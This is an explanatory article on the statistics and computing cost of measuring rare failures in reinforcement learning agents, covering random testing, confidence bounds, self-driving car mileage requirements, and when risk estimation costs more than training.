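# The cost of measuring rare failures in reinforcement learning agents, and the limits of random testing

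## What does it mean to measure an agent's risk of failure?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action, and it receives a numerical reward that its designers define so that it is higher for good behaviour than for bad. Training increases the agent's average reward. Where a mistake can injure someone or destroy something, the people responsible also need to know how often the agent fails badly. This is hard to measure when failures are rare, because a tester may run the agent many thousands of times and see none.

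In December 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, reported that random testing sometimes could not evaluate an agent properly even when it used as much computation as the agent's training.

### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) distinguishes continual tasks, which can go on forever, from episodic tasks, which stop at a final state and begin again from a new starting state. One run from start to end is called an episode, or rollout. An episode can be a drive along a racetrack, or a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the replies of both sides.

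The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The usual measure of a policy's quality is its average return over many episodes.

Episodes can start differently. Murphy mentions video games that randomly generate a new level each time the agent plays, so it faces a series of related tasks instead of a single one. An agent can do well on nearly all of these levels and badly on a few.

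### The failure probability

Uesato and colleagues write x for the initial condition, which is the starting situation of an episode, such as a track shape or a body pose. The tester can set x, but in normal use it comes from a probability distribution P_X. A second variable, Z, which the tester neither sees nor controls, covers everything else that chance decides during the episode, including any randomness in the agent's choice of actions and any noise in the environment.

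The failure indicator c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is its average when both the initial condition and the remaining randomness vary as they do in normal use:

p = E[c(X, Z)]

Here X is an initial condition drawn at random from P_X, and E denotes the average. An agent with p = 0.001 fails, on average, in one episode out of a thousand. Random testing, also known as vanilla Monte Carlo, estimates p by running the agent from initial conditions drawn from P_X and dividing the number of failures by the number of episodes.

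This average can be taken in two steps. Averaging over Z with x fixed gives f(x) = E[c(x, Z)], the chance of failure from that starting situation. Averaging f over P_X then gives the failure probability p. Suppose two agents both have p = 1/100,000. The first always fails from one starting situation in 100,000 and never from the others, while the second has a 1/100,000 chance of failing wherever it starts. Random testing with a fresh starting situation each time cannot distinguish them, because both fail once per 100,000 episodes on average. A tester who can choose x can repeat the first agent's failure at will after finding a bad starting situation, but no choice of x makes the second agent more likely to fail. Choosing starting situations deliberately can therefore help only to the extent that f varies with x.

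For at least one kind of agent, the chance of failure varies a great deal from one environment to another. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that navigate 3D mazes and match human performance on average. Random sampling almost never turned up a maze with a high chance of failure. A deliberate search did, and the chance of failure stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, leaving mazes that look easy.

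The value of p depends on how people define failure and which distribution they choose, so it can change even when the agent doesn't. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, where a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Widening those margins raises p. Testers build the distribution from expert judgement or recorded data. If real roads have more sharp bends than the simulated ones, an accurate estimate of p in the simulator will still be wrong for the road. A failure rate per episode also means little until the tester has fixed the episode's length, since a longer drive offers more chances to crash.

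### Why a good average return is weak evidence of safety

In principle, we don't need a separate failure probability if the penalty for a crash is large enough, because an agent that crashes too often will then have a poor expected return. However, that expected return is hard to estimate from a limited number of tests.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a company that builds self-driving cars and decides that one crash for which its car is to blame outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without fault. Give each good mile a reward of 1 and each crash a penalty of 100 million. With a chance p of a crash per mile, the expected return per mile is roughly

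1 − 100,000,000 × p

and it turns negative once p exceeds one in 100 million. Above that rate the company would do better to keep the car off the road. Now take a car that crashes once in 10 million miles. Its expected return is about −9 per mile, which is dreadful. Yet a test drive of a million miles has about a 90% chance of passing without a crash, and in that case the measured average is exactly +1 per mile, the same as for a perfect car. Nearly all of the expected loss sits in an event that the test will probably miss.

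In practice, rewards seldom include penalties that large, which makes the average even less informative. For example, one walking robot might score 900 in every episode and never fall, while another scores 901 except in one episode in a thousand, when it falls at the start and scores nothing. The second robot averages 900.1, so it ranks higher by average return. Discounting can shrink the effect of a failure further. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash at step 500 contributes less than one per cent of its nominal value to the return. It therefore makes sense to define failure separately from the reward function and to measure p directly.

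The more episodes an agent will run after release, the smaller the failure probability p that matters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a September 2026 paper, points out that with more than a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

### Finding a failure and estimating the risk

Testers use "evaluation" for two different goals. Failure search means finding at least one failure in as few episodes as possible. Risk estimation means estimating p to a stated accuracy, such as within a factor of three.

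The same division exists under other names in the older engineering literature on aircraft, cars and robots. Corso and colleagues call the search for any failure "falsification" and the estimation of p "failure probability estimation". They place a third task between these two, "most-likely failure analysis", which looks for the failure with the highest probability under the model of the environment. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing autonomous systems, also treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

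An engineer who is still building the system mostly wants failure search. The engineer can replay a specific track on which the car hits the wall, diagnose the failure, and perhaps add the track to the training data. Corso and colleagues value falsification because it finds previously unknown failure modes and identifies the regions where a system operates safely. Risk estimation helps whoever has to decide whether to release the system. Corso and colleagues connect it with acceptance and certification, where the question is whether p is below some threshold. A company also needs it when choosing between two versions of an agent.

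Succeeding at one task does not mean succeeding at the other. A single failure from a starting situation that can occur in normal use proves that p is above zero, but p could still be one in a hundred or one in a billion. For a driving agent used a million times a day, the first would mean 10,000 crashes a day and the second about one every three years. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the search may have been poor. Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe either when adequate exploration has found no failure or when the estimated probability of failure is acceptably low. The first criterion is therefore only as reliable as the testers' judgment that the exploration was adequate.

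Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no failure is possible, would give stronger assurance. But it is hard to scale to large systems, and Corso and colleagues leave it out of their survey partly for that reason. The risk measurement methods discussed here treat the agent as a black box. The tester sets the initial condition, runs the episode and records what happened.

### Which situations the tester may choose

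The word "adversarial" is common in this literature and can mislead. In image recognition, it usually refers to tampering. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels a race car with more than 99% confidence after someone changed each pixel by an amount too small to see. An ordinary camera would almost never produce such an image.

The adversary in the 2018 experiments has much less freedom. It can only choose an initial condition that the agent could meet anyway under P_X. It does not alter what the agent observes, and it has no control over Z. An adversarial initial condition is therefore an unusual but possible starting situation from which the agent fails or is likely to fail. The failures found this way matter in practice because users would eventually run into them without an adversary. Kohli and colleagues compare the approach with red-teaming, the practice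 of attacking one's own software to find its weaknesses, but their tests also cover failures that arise naturally, for example because the agent has not generalised to an unfamiliar situation.

However, we can infer little from a low p about how an agent behaves under deliberate attack, and nothing about situations to which P_X gives no probability. The set-up is also simpler than the one Corso and colleagues survey, in which the adversary can disturb the environment at every time step (with a gust of wind or a swerving car, for example) and not just at the start.

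### What a test costs

The episode is the natural unit for the amount of testing, and most comparisons between methods count episodes. Whoever pays for the testing also cares about computing time and waiting time. Uesato and colleagues equate 8 million simulated episodes with 231 days on one processor, or about 2.5 seconds per episode. A laboratory with 231 processors could finish in a day, but its computing bill would be the same.

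Testing outside a simulator quickly becomes expensive. The car company in the earlier example would have to pay for vehicles, fuel and safety drivers over roughly 100 million miles. Deciding whether an episode was a failure can also add to the cost. A simulator detects a collision with a wall automatically, but a person often has to judge whether an agent's written answer was dangerous, and reviewers' time can then run out before processor time does.

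### The two agents of the 2018 experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested their methods on two simulated tasks, Driving and Humanoid.

The driving experiment runs in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator. The initial condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if the car hits a wall. The researchers trained a population of learners side by side, with about 270,000 episodes per learner and about 1.3 million in total. Any comparison between the amount of training and testing changes by a factor of about five depending on which figure is used. The failure probability in this experiment is for the test tracks, which were easier than the training tracks. Training on harder tracks is a sensible way to build a robust driver, and it also tends to make failures in testing rarer.

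Humanoid runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The agent controls a simulated human body and fails if the body falls. The initial condition is one of 60 million standing poses. Training took about 275,000 episodes, over 8 hours on 32 CPU workers and one GPU (a processor suited to training neural networks). The episode counts for both tasks are estimates that assume every training episode ran to the maximum length, so the true counts are higher if any ended early.

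Simulated humanoids remain a demanding test case for this kind of work. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a June 2026 study, the humanoid's starting situation has 47 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a limited number of evenly spread tests could not reveal the shape of the failure regions, and the study maps those regions only for its other three environments.

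## How many random episodes does it take to find or measure a rare failure?

The number of episodes a random test needs depends on how many failures it must produce on average. This average is np, where n is the number of episodes and p is the probability of failure in each one. The failure probability is the only property of the agent that affects this average, so the same figures hold for a simulated humanoid and a car on a racetrack. The table shows how many episodes several goals require when an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, assuming that episodes are independent and p stays constant.

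| Goal | Expected failures (np) | Episodes if p = 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the first failure, on average | 1 | 100,000 |
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 3.0 | 300,000 |
| Estimate p to within a factor of three, with 95% probability | 4.7 | 470,000 |
| Estimate p to within 20%, with 95% probability | 96 | 9.6 million |
| Estimate p to within 10%, with 95% probability | 384 | 38.4 million |

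### Waiting for the first failure

Let W be the expected number of episodes up to and including the first failure. The tester always runs at least one episode. With probability 1 − p the agent succeeds in that episode, and the expected number of further episodes is again W. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

Individual waits vary widely around this average. Half of all testers would see a failure within about 0.69/p episodes, while an unlucky few would wait several times 1/p. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is

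(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A tester who runs n = 1/p episodes, the average number needed to see a first failure, has about a 37% chance of seeing none. Lowering that chance to 5% means setting np = ln 20, or about 3.0, so a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 3/p episodes. A 99% chance requires about 4.6/p.

The formula in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives a chance of e^(−2), or 13.5%, of detecting no failures in 2/p episodes. In Appendix A, Uesato and colleagues mistakenly write that this chance is more than 50%. That would be true of 1/(2p) episodes, where the chance is 61%. The error doesn't affect their experiments, and they apply the formula correctly in a footnote to the main text.

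### What a test without failures proves

If an agent completes n random episodes without failing, the tester can give 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because an agent with p above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day.

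The introduction to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives 1/ε as the minimum number of episodes needed for confidence that the failure rate is below ε, but 1/ε episodes without a failure give only 63% confidence.

The 95% means that if p were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would be clean. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is safe. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior belief about the failure rate. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) represents this belief with a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β. After k failures in n episodes, the parameters become α + k and β + n. With a nearly flat prior (α = 1 and β close to zero), a clean test gives the rule of three again. A larger starting β has the same effect as having already run β episodes without a failure, so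 it shortens the remaining test by that many episodes, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the evidence behind the prior.

The bound rises to 4.7/n if the agent fails once during the test, and to 6.3/n if it fails twice. A company that wants 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000 episodes with no failures, about 474,000 with one, or 630,000 with two. It should choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans for 300,000 episodes but extends the test to 474,000 whenever it sees one failure, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

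Such a test also rejects many good agents. An agent whose failure probability is half the permitted limit has a 22% chance of completing the 300,000 episodes without a failure. Even an agent whose failure probability is a tenth of the limit fails the test about a quarter of the time.

### Estimating the failure probability

To estimate p, the tester divides the number of failures K by n. When p is small and n is large, K follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np:

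P(K = k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

Suppose n random episodes produce K failures, when the true failure rate p predicts m = np. The estimate K/n is within a factor of 3 of p if K lies between m/3 and 3m. For m = 5, that means between 2 and 15 failures. The estimate is too low if K is 0 or 1, which has probability e^(−5)(1 + 5), or about 4%, and too high if K is 16 or more, which has probability below 0.01%. The total probability of a miss first drops to 5% at about m = 4.7, so a factor-3 estimate at 95% confidence takes roughly 4.7/p episodes. The 2018 Humanoid experiment fits this: random testing needed 510,000 episodes for an agent that failed about once in 110,000, or about 4.6 expected failures.

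When a random test of this size gives a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate, the estimate is almost always too low, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

With so few failures, a longer test can also be less reliable than a shorter one. K is a whole number, so the chance of a miss jumps each time the lower limit m/3 passes a whole number. Just below m = 3, a single failure still gives an estimate within a factor of 3, and the chance of a miss is about 5%. Just above m = 3, a single failure gives an estimate slightly under p/3, and the chance of a miss is 20%. That chance falls back to 5% at m = 4.7, jumps from about 2% to 6% at m = 6, and stays below 5% from m = 6.3 onwards. Uesato and colleagues found similar jagged curves in their plots and attributed them to the small samples, not to noise in their measurements.

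Higher accuracy takes many more episodes. The standard deviation of K is √m, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√m. For 95% of estimates to fall within 10% of the true value, 1.96/√m must equal 0.1, which gives m = 384, or 384/p episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

All of these sample sizes depend on p, which the tester doesn't know in advance. One way around this is to fix the number of failures and let the number of episodes vary. A tester who continues until the fourth failure, then divides four by the number of episodes, gets an estimate within a factor of 3 of p about 95% of the time. This takes 4/p episodes on average. However, the tester can't know beforehand how long the test will last, and for a very safe agent it may never finish.

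Better statistics cannot reduce the number of episodes needed by much. Suppose a method uses n random episodes to estimate any agent's failure probability to within a factor of 3, with 95% reliability. Suppose also that one agent fails with probability p per episode and another is so safe that it almost never fails in n episodes. If neither agent fails during the test, their results are identical, so the method gives both the same estimate. That estimate must be right for the safer agent, because that agent almost always finishes the test without failing. It is then wrong for the riskier agent whenever that agent also finishes without failing, which happens with probability e^(−np). Keeping this probability below 5% takes at least 3/p episodes.

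For small errors, the limit comes from the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate of the failure probability p from n independent yes-or-no outcomes can have a variance below p(1 − p)/n, and the observed failure fraction K/n already has that variance. To get the same accuracy from fewer episodes, a tester has to learn more from each episode than whether it failed, or draw episodes from a different distribution, as importance sampling does.

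### When a single loss is enormous

Machine learning researchers often justify testing on a random sample with Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss that always lies between 0 and a, it guarantees that the true average exceeds the measured one by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

This formula works well when a is small and moderate accuracy is enough. For example, about 15,000 samples suffice to measure an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. For rare failures, it is very wasteful even when the loss is just 0 or 1. With ε = 1/100,000, it requires 15 billion episodes, whereas the rule of three requires 300,000 episodes without a failure. The difference arises because the inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it must allow for the most variable case, in which the agent fails half the time.

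A huge penalty makes the gap much wider. In the earlier car company example, the penalty for one crash equals the reward for 100 million good miles. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the average return per mile to within the value of one good mile would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, puts all driving in the United States at nearly 3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, the test would take the whole country about 5,000 years.

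The number of miles actually needed is far smaller, although still large. If the car crashes once in 100 million miles, the standard deviation of the return per mile is about 10,000, and roughly 400 million miles would give the same accuracy. But the tester can't estimate that standard deviation from a test without crashes. Every mile in such a test earns exactly 1, so the measured standard deviation and the usual error bar are both zero, as if the average were known perfectly. Counting crashes and applying the rule of three avoids both problems, because the count doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

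### Road safety in miles

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars, treating each mile as an episode. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a car would have to drive for each goal, at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
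|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three again, which here divides 3.0 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles. The last row also requires that a car that really is 20% better have an 80% chance of passing. Without that requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough for deaths, but half of all such cars would fail the test. Smaller improvements are harder to prove, and for a car only 5% better than human drivers, the figure for deaths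 rises to 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show their cars are safe before release through test driving alone. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes. Even with no crashes, that distance would have fallen slightly short of the lowest requirement in the table.

### What robotaxis have measured since then

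Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes their crash rates for five American areas and estimates how often human drivers would have crashed on similar roads there. Based on these figures, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers. They had about 80 crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an estimated 437 for human drivers.

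These counts are large enough to measure the rates fairly precisely, with a random error of about 15% for injury crashes and 22% for airbag crashes. The human benchmarks are less certain, partly because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though it acknowledges that this share may vary by location. However, the adjustment cannot explain a gap of more than 80%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar gap, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, it estimated an overall crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

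Crashes with a serious or fatal injury are much rarer. Waymo's figures imply three, against about 58 for human drivers. The 95% Poisson interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is far below 58, so Waymo's rate is clearly lower than that of human drivers. But the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times it. Showing that a car is much safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles than measuring how safe it is. Most of Kalra and Paddock's larger figures come from assuming an improvement of only 20%.

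Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. In Los Angeles the expected number is about 10, so having none is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. In Austin it is 3.6, just above the threshold of three. In Atlanta it is only 1.9, and human drivers would also have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

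Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. It also rests on a national death rate that includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below this national rate, they would need about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of showing at 95% confidence that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so at the pace of the following three months, reaching 580 million would take another year and a half. Measuring such a low death rate to within 20% would take 44 billion miles.

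Waymo's mileage also combines all its software and hardware versions, because dividing it up would leave too few miles for each. Miles driven by an earlier version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two drive alike. Waymo collected these miles in a commercial taxi service, so they measure how safe the cars have been since release. They don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who were concerned with proving safety before release.

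### The "curse of rarity"

The same scarcity of failures can slow training. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that this scarcity and the enormous variety of traffic situations are together the root cause of the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe. At each training step, the computer averages over many samples to estimate how to change the neural network. In their model, ordinary driving adds random noise to this average but nothing to its expected value, so all of the useful information comes from rare critical events, which include near misses as well as crashes.

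If a share ρ of the samples is critical, setting the contribution of all the others to zero leaves the average correct and reduces its variance to at most ρ times what it was. When one sample in a million is critical, standard training therefore needs about a million times as many samples to reach the same precision. This result assumes that a sample's squared contribution is unrelated to whether it is critical. Liu and Feng consider that plausible particularly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. It is less obvious later on, so the factor of a million is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. In practice, developers also have to work out which samples are critical before they can set the rest to zero.

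The calculation doesn't apply to measuring p. When a tester counts failures, every successful episode contributes exactly zero, so there is no noise from ordinary episodes to remove, and the only difficulty is that failures are so rare.

Measuring a failure rate takes much less random testing when the agent fails often. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Measuring that rate to within 10% would take about 128,000 miles of random driving, compared with 128 million for a car as safe as the average human driver.

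## When does measuring the risk cost more than training the agent?

In the Humanoid experiment of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, random testing needed more episodes than training, although developers usually expect testing to need much less computing. The table compares the training with random tests of the finished agent, which failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Processor time for the tests assumes 2.5 seconds per episode, and the last column shows how long each job takes on the 32 CPU workers used for training.

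| Job | Episodes | Relative to training | Processor-days | Time on 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 275,000 | 1 | 10.7, plus a GPU | 8 hours |
| Reach the first failure, on average | 110,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 hours |
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 330,000 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 7 hours |
| Estimate p to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 11 hours |
| Reference value of p | 20 million | 73 | 578 | 18 days |

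A developer who tested this agent for as many episodes as it trained would expect to see 2.5 failures, with an 8% chance of seeing none. Most developers test for fewer episodes. Testing for a tenth as many would raise the chance of seeing no failures to 78%.

The last row applies to the research rather than to ordinary testing, because Uesato and colleagues needed an accurate value of p to judge the error in the estimates that took less computation. Even this value is not exact, since 20 million random episodes contain only about 180 failures at this rate, which leaves a random error of about 15% at 95% confidence.

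Training and testing are closer in processor time than in episodes. Training took 256 processor-hours and 8 hours on a GPU. A random test with a 95% chance of finding a failure takes about 229 processor-hours, slightly less than training, and the factor-3 estimate takes about 353. The estimate is more expensive than training only if an hour on the GPU costs less than about 12 hours on one CPU worker. Cloud providers charge more than that for most GPUs, so the estimate and training probably cost similar amounts. The figure of 2.5 seconds per episode looks reliable. In an earlier workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, random testing took 77 hours and a median of 110,000 episodes to find one Humanoid failure, which also works out at 2.5 seconds per episode.

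In Driving, by contrast, a factor-3 estimate took 11,000 random episodes, about 4% of one learner's training and less than 1% of the training of all the learners together. If such an estimate needs 4.7/p episodes, where p is the failure probability, the driving agent failed about once in 2,300 episodes. Random testing is enough to discover that such an agent crashes. Uesato and colleagues claim only that matching the training budget is sometimes not enough, which was true of their other task but not of Driving.

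### The crossover

A random test takes k/p episodes, where k is 3 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, 4.7 for a factor-3 estimate and 384 for an estimate within 10%. If training took N episodes, the test is longer than the training when k/p is greater than N, which means

p < k/N

For a factor-3 estimate, the crossover is at about one failure in 59,000 episodes (4.7/275,000) for the Humanoid agent and about one in 57,000 for the driving agent. The two tasks used almost the same amount of training per learner, so nearly all of the difference in the amount of testing they need comes from p. The Humanoid agent's failure rate was about half its crossover value, and the driving agent's was about 25 times its crossover value.

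The product pN is the number of failures we would expect if the finished agent ran for as many episodes as its training lasted. Equivalently, then, testing takes more episodes than training when pN is less than k.

This assumes that a training episode and a test episode cost the same. Training episodes usually cost more because the computer also has to update the neural network. If the whole training run costs C and one test episode costs c, the condition becomes

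p < kc/C

The more a training run costs, therefore, the rarer failures must be before measuring the risk costs more than training. Expensive tests have the opposite effect, so a team that trains in a cheap simulator and tests on real roads may spend more on testing than on training even when the agent fails fairly often.

The training log can't replace the test, even though it already contains N episodes. The agent changed throughout those episodes, and many learning algorithms add random actions so that the agent explores. A fall in the log may have come from an earlier version of the agent, and a lack of falls near the end is evidence from only a short stretch of training.

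### Does training leave the failure probability near 1/N?

If agents typically finished training with pN between 1 and 5, measuring the risk would usually take longer than training. We might expect pN to end up near this range because an agent learns to avoid failures partly by experiencing them, and once p is close to 1/N, doubling the length of training would add only about one more failure.

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose each failure during training removes a fixed share a of the failure probability that remains. Failures occur at a rate of p per episode, so p falls by about ap² per episode. If p₀ is the failure probability at the start, then after N episodes

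1/p ≈ 1/p₀ + aN

When N is large, p is about 1/(aN), so pN is about 1/a however long the training lasts. If each failure removes 1% of the remaining risk, the finished agent would fail about 100 times in N episodes, and a factor-3 test would take about 5% as many episodes as the training. Testing takes more episodes than training only if each failure removes more than about a fifth of the remaining risk.

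The model explains why p might shrink in proportion to 1/N, but not why pN would be as small as 5. The driving agent's pN of about 117 corresponds to a share of just under 1% per failure. The Humanoid agent's 2.5 corresponds to 40%, which seems too high for a neural network that changes in small steps. That agent probably learned to avoid rare falls through other experience, such as stumbles it recovered from or more common falls with the same cause.

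*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that learning slows when failures become rare. Its simulated four-legged robot, Go2, already failed only 3.58 times in 10,000 rollouts, or about once in 2,800. Further training on randomly collected data barely helped, with 3.57 failures per 10,000 after the first round and 3.89 after the third. With data from terrain selected using a learned risk score, the rate fell to 2.48 after three rounds. The two versions also differed in training settings and in the amount of accumulated data, so the choice of terrain may not account for the whole gap.

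Random data still worked well on a simulated robot arm that failed far more often, cutting its failure rate from 5.84% of rollouts to 3.27%. This fits the idea that random data stops helping when it contains too few failures. In another test, however, random data raised a robot's failure rate from 14.4% to 20.7%, even though failures were plentiful. That robot learned by imitating expert demonstrations, and a shortage of failures cannot be the only obstacle in such a system.

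He and colleagues also point out a gap in the argument from rarity. Informative situations need not be rare just because failures are. A starting situation is informative for training if a small change to the policy would change the chance of failure from it, and this can be true of many situations that nearly always end well.

Developers can also lower p without adding any episodes. In Driving, harder training tracks made failures about 20 times rarer. Uesato and colleagues also used demonstrations, recorded examples of behaviour for the agent to learn from, which made failures about four times rarer. Even a fourfold reduction could decide whether measuring the risk takes more episodes than training. If the Humanoid agent had failed once in 27,500 episodes instead of once in 110,000, a factor-3 estimate would have taken about 129,000 episodes, less than half the number used to train it.

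The variety of training situations also matters. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a 2026 study of simulated driving, trained agents on different numbers of maps using self-play, in which copies of the agent drive among each other and learn from the encounters. Without any human data, agents trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests. The share fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, a difference small enough to be noise. An agent can train on the same ten maps for any number of episodes and still be dangerous on a new one, so N alone is a poor predictor of p.

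### Robustness can fall as training continues

Uesato and colleagues found that some earlier checkpoints of their Humanoid agent (copies saved during training) failed less often than later ones. This means that p does not simply follow 1/N, and the last version of an agent is not always the safest.

In the workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 evenly spaced Humanoid checkpoints. Deliberately chosen tests led them to one that failed once in 100,000 episodes. The same amount of random testing typically led to one that failed once in 30,000. Keeping the last checkpoint without any testing would have been better than random testing, since it failed once in 50,000.

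A weak training signal would explain this drift. The walking robot in the earlier example scores about 900 unless it falls, so doubling its rate of falls from one in 100,000 episodes to one in 50,000 lowers its average return by only 0.009. An update that did this but raised the return in ordinary episodes by 0.1 would count as an improvement.

The drift also affects how to read the Humanoid comparison, because Uesato and colleagues had selected the checkpoints in their failure search experiment for robustness. For an unselected last checkpoint that fails once in 50,000 episodes, it takes 150,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and 235,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3. Both are below the 275,000 episodes of training, so the claim that testing needs more episodes than training would not hold for that agent. But the workshop paper also mentions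 a final Humanoid agent that failed only once in 150,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training, and for that agent the claim clearly holds. Whether testing needs more episodes than training can therefore vary from one training run to the next, or within a single run.

Selecting a robust checkpoint is still sensible, but it requires test episodes. If ten checkpoints each fail once in 50,000 episodes, measuring their failure rates to within a factor of three by random testing would take 2.35 million episodes, more than eight times as many as training. Comparing several versions of an agent can therefore take more episodes than training, even when p is well above k/N.

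### Larger training runs

Since 2018, driving agents have trained on far more experience, and the testing they need has shrunk relative to their training. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. In simulation, the finished policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents.

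At that rate, the policy would have about 530 incidents over a distance as long as its training. Estimating the rate to within a factor of 3 takes about 14 million km, less than 1% of the training distance. Gigaflow simulates a million km for less than $5, so the test costs up to about $70 and the training up to $8,000. On the computer that ran the training for just under 10 days, the test would take about two hours. The test comes near the cost of training only if the estimate must be precise. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take 1.15 billion km.

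As the Gigaflow agents improved, the network had little left to learn from most of their training data, which showed uneventful traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples before each update. They still had to simulate the discarded driving, which helps explain why the training distance was so much longer than the distance between incidents.

The gap is wider still in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents on nine-second traffic scenes for a billion steps, equivalent to about 11 million full-length drives. The collision rate was 0.44% on 10,000 scenes that the agents had not seen before, compared with 0.38% on the training scenes. The agents had therefore generalised well, and unfamiliar scenes cannot explain most of the remaining collisions. About 1,100 random drives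 are enough to estimate a rate of 0.44% to within a factor of three.

| Agent | Amount of training | One failure per | Failures expected in that amount (pN) | Factor-3 test as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, selected checkpoint | 275,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes | 2.5 | 185% |
| Humanoid, last checkpoint | 275,000 episodes | 50,000 episodes | 5.5 | 85% |
| Driving (2018), one learner | 270,000 episodes | 2,300 episodes | 117 | 4% |
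| Gigaflow | 1.6 billion km | 3 million km | 530 | 0.9% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 11 million drives | 230 drives | 48,000 | 0.01% |

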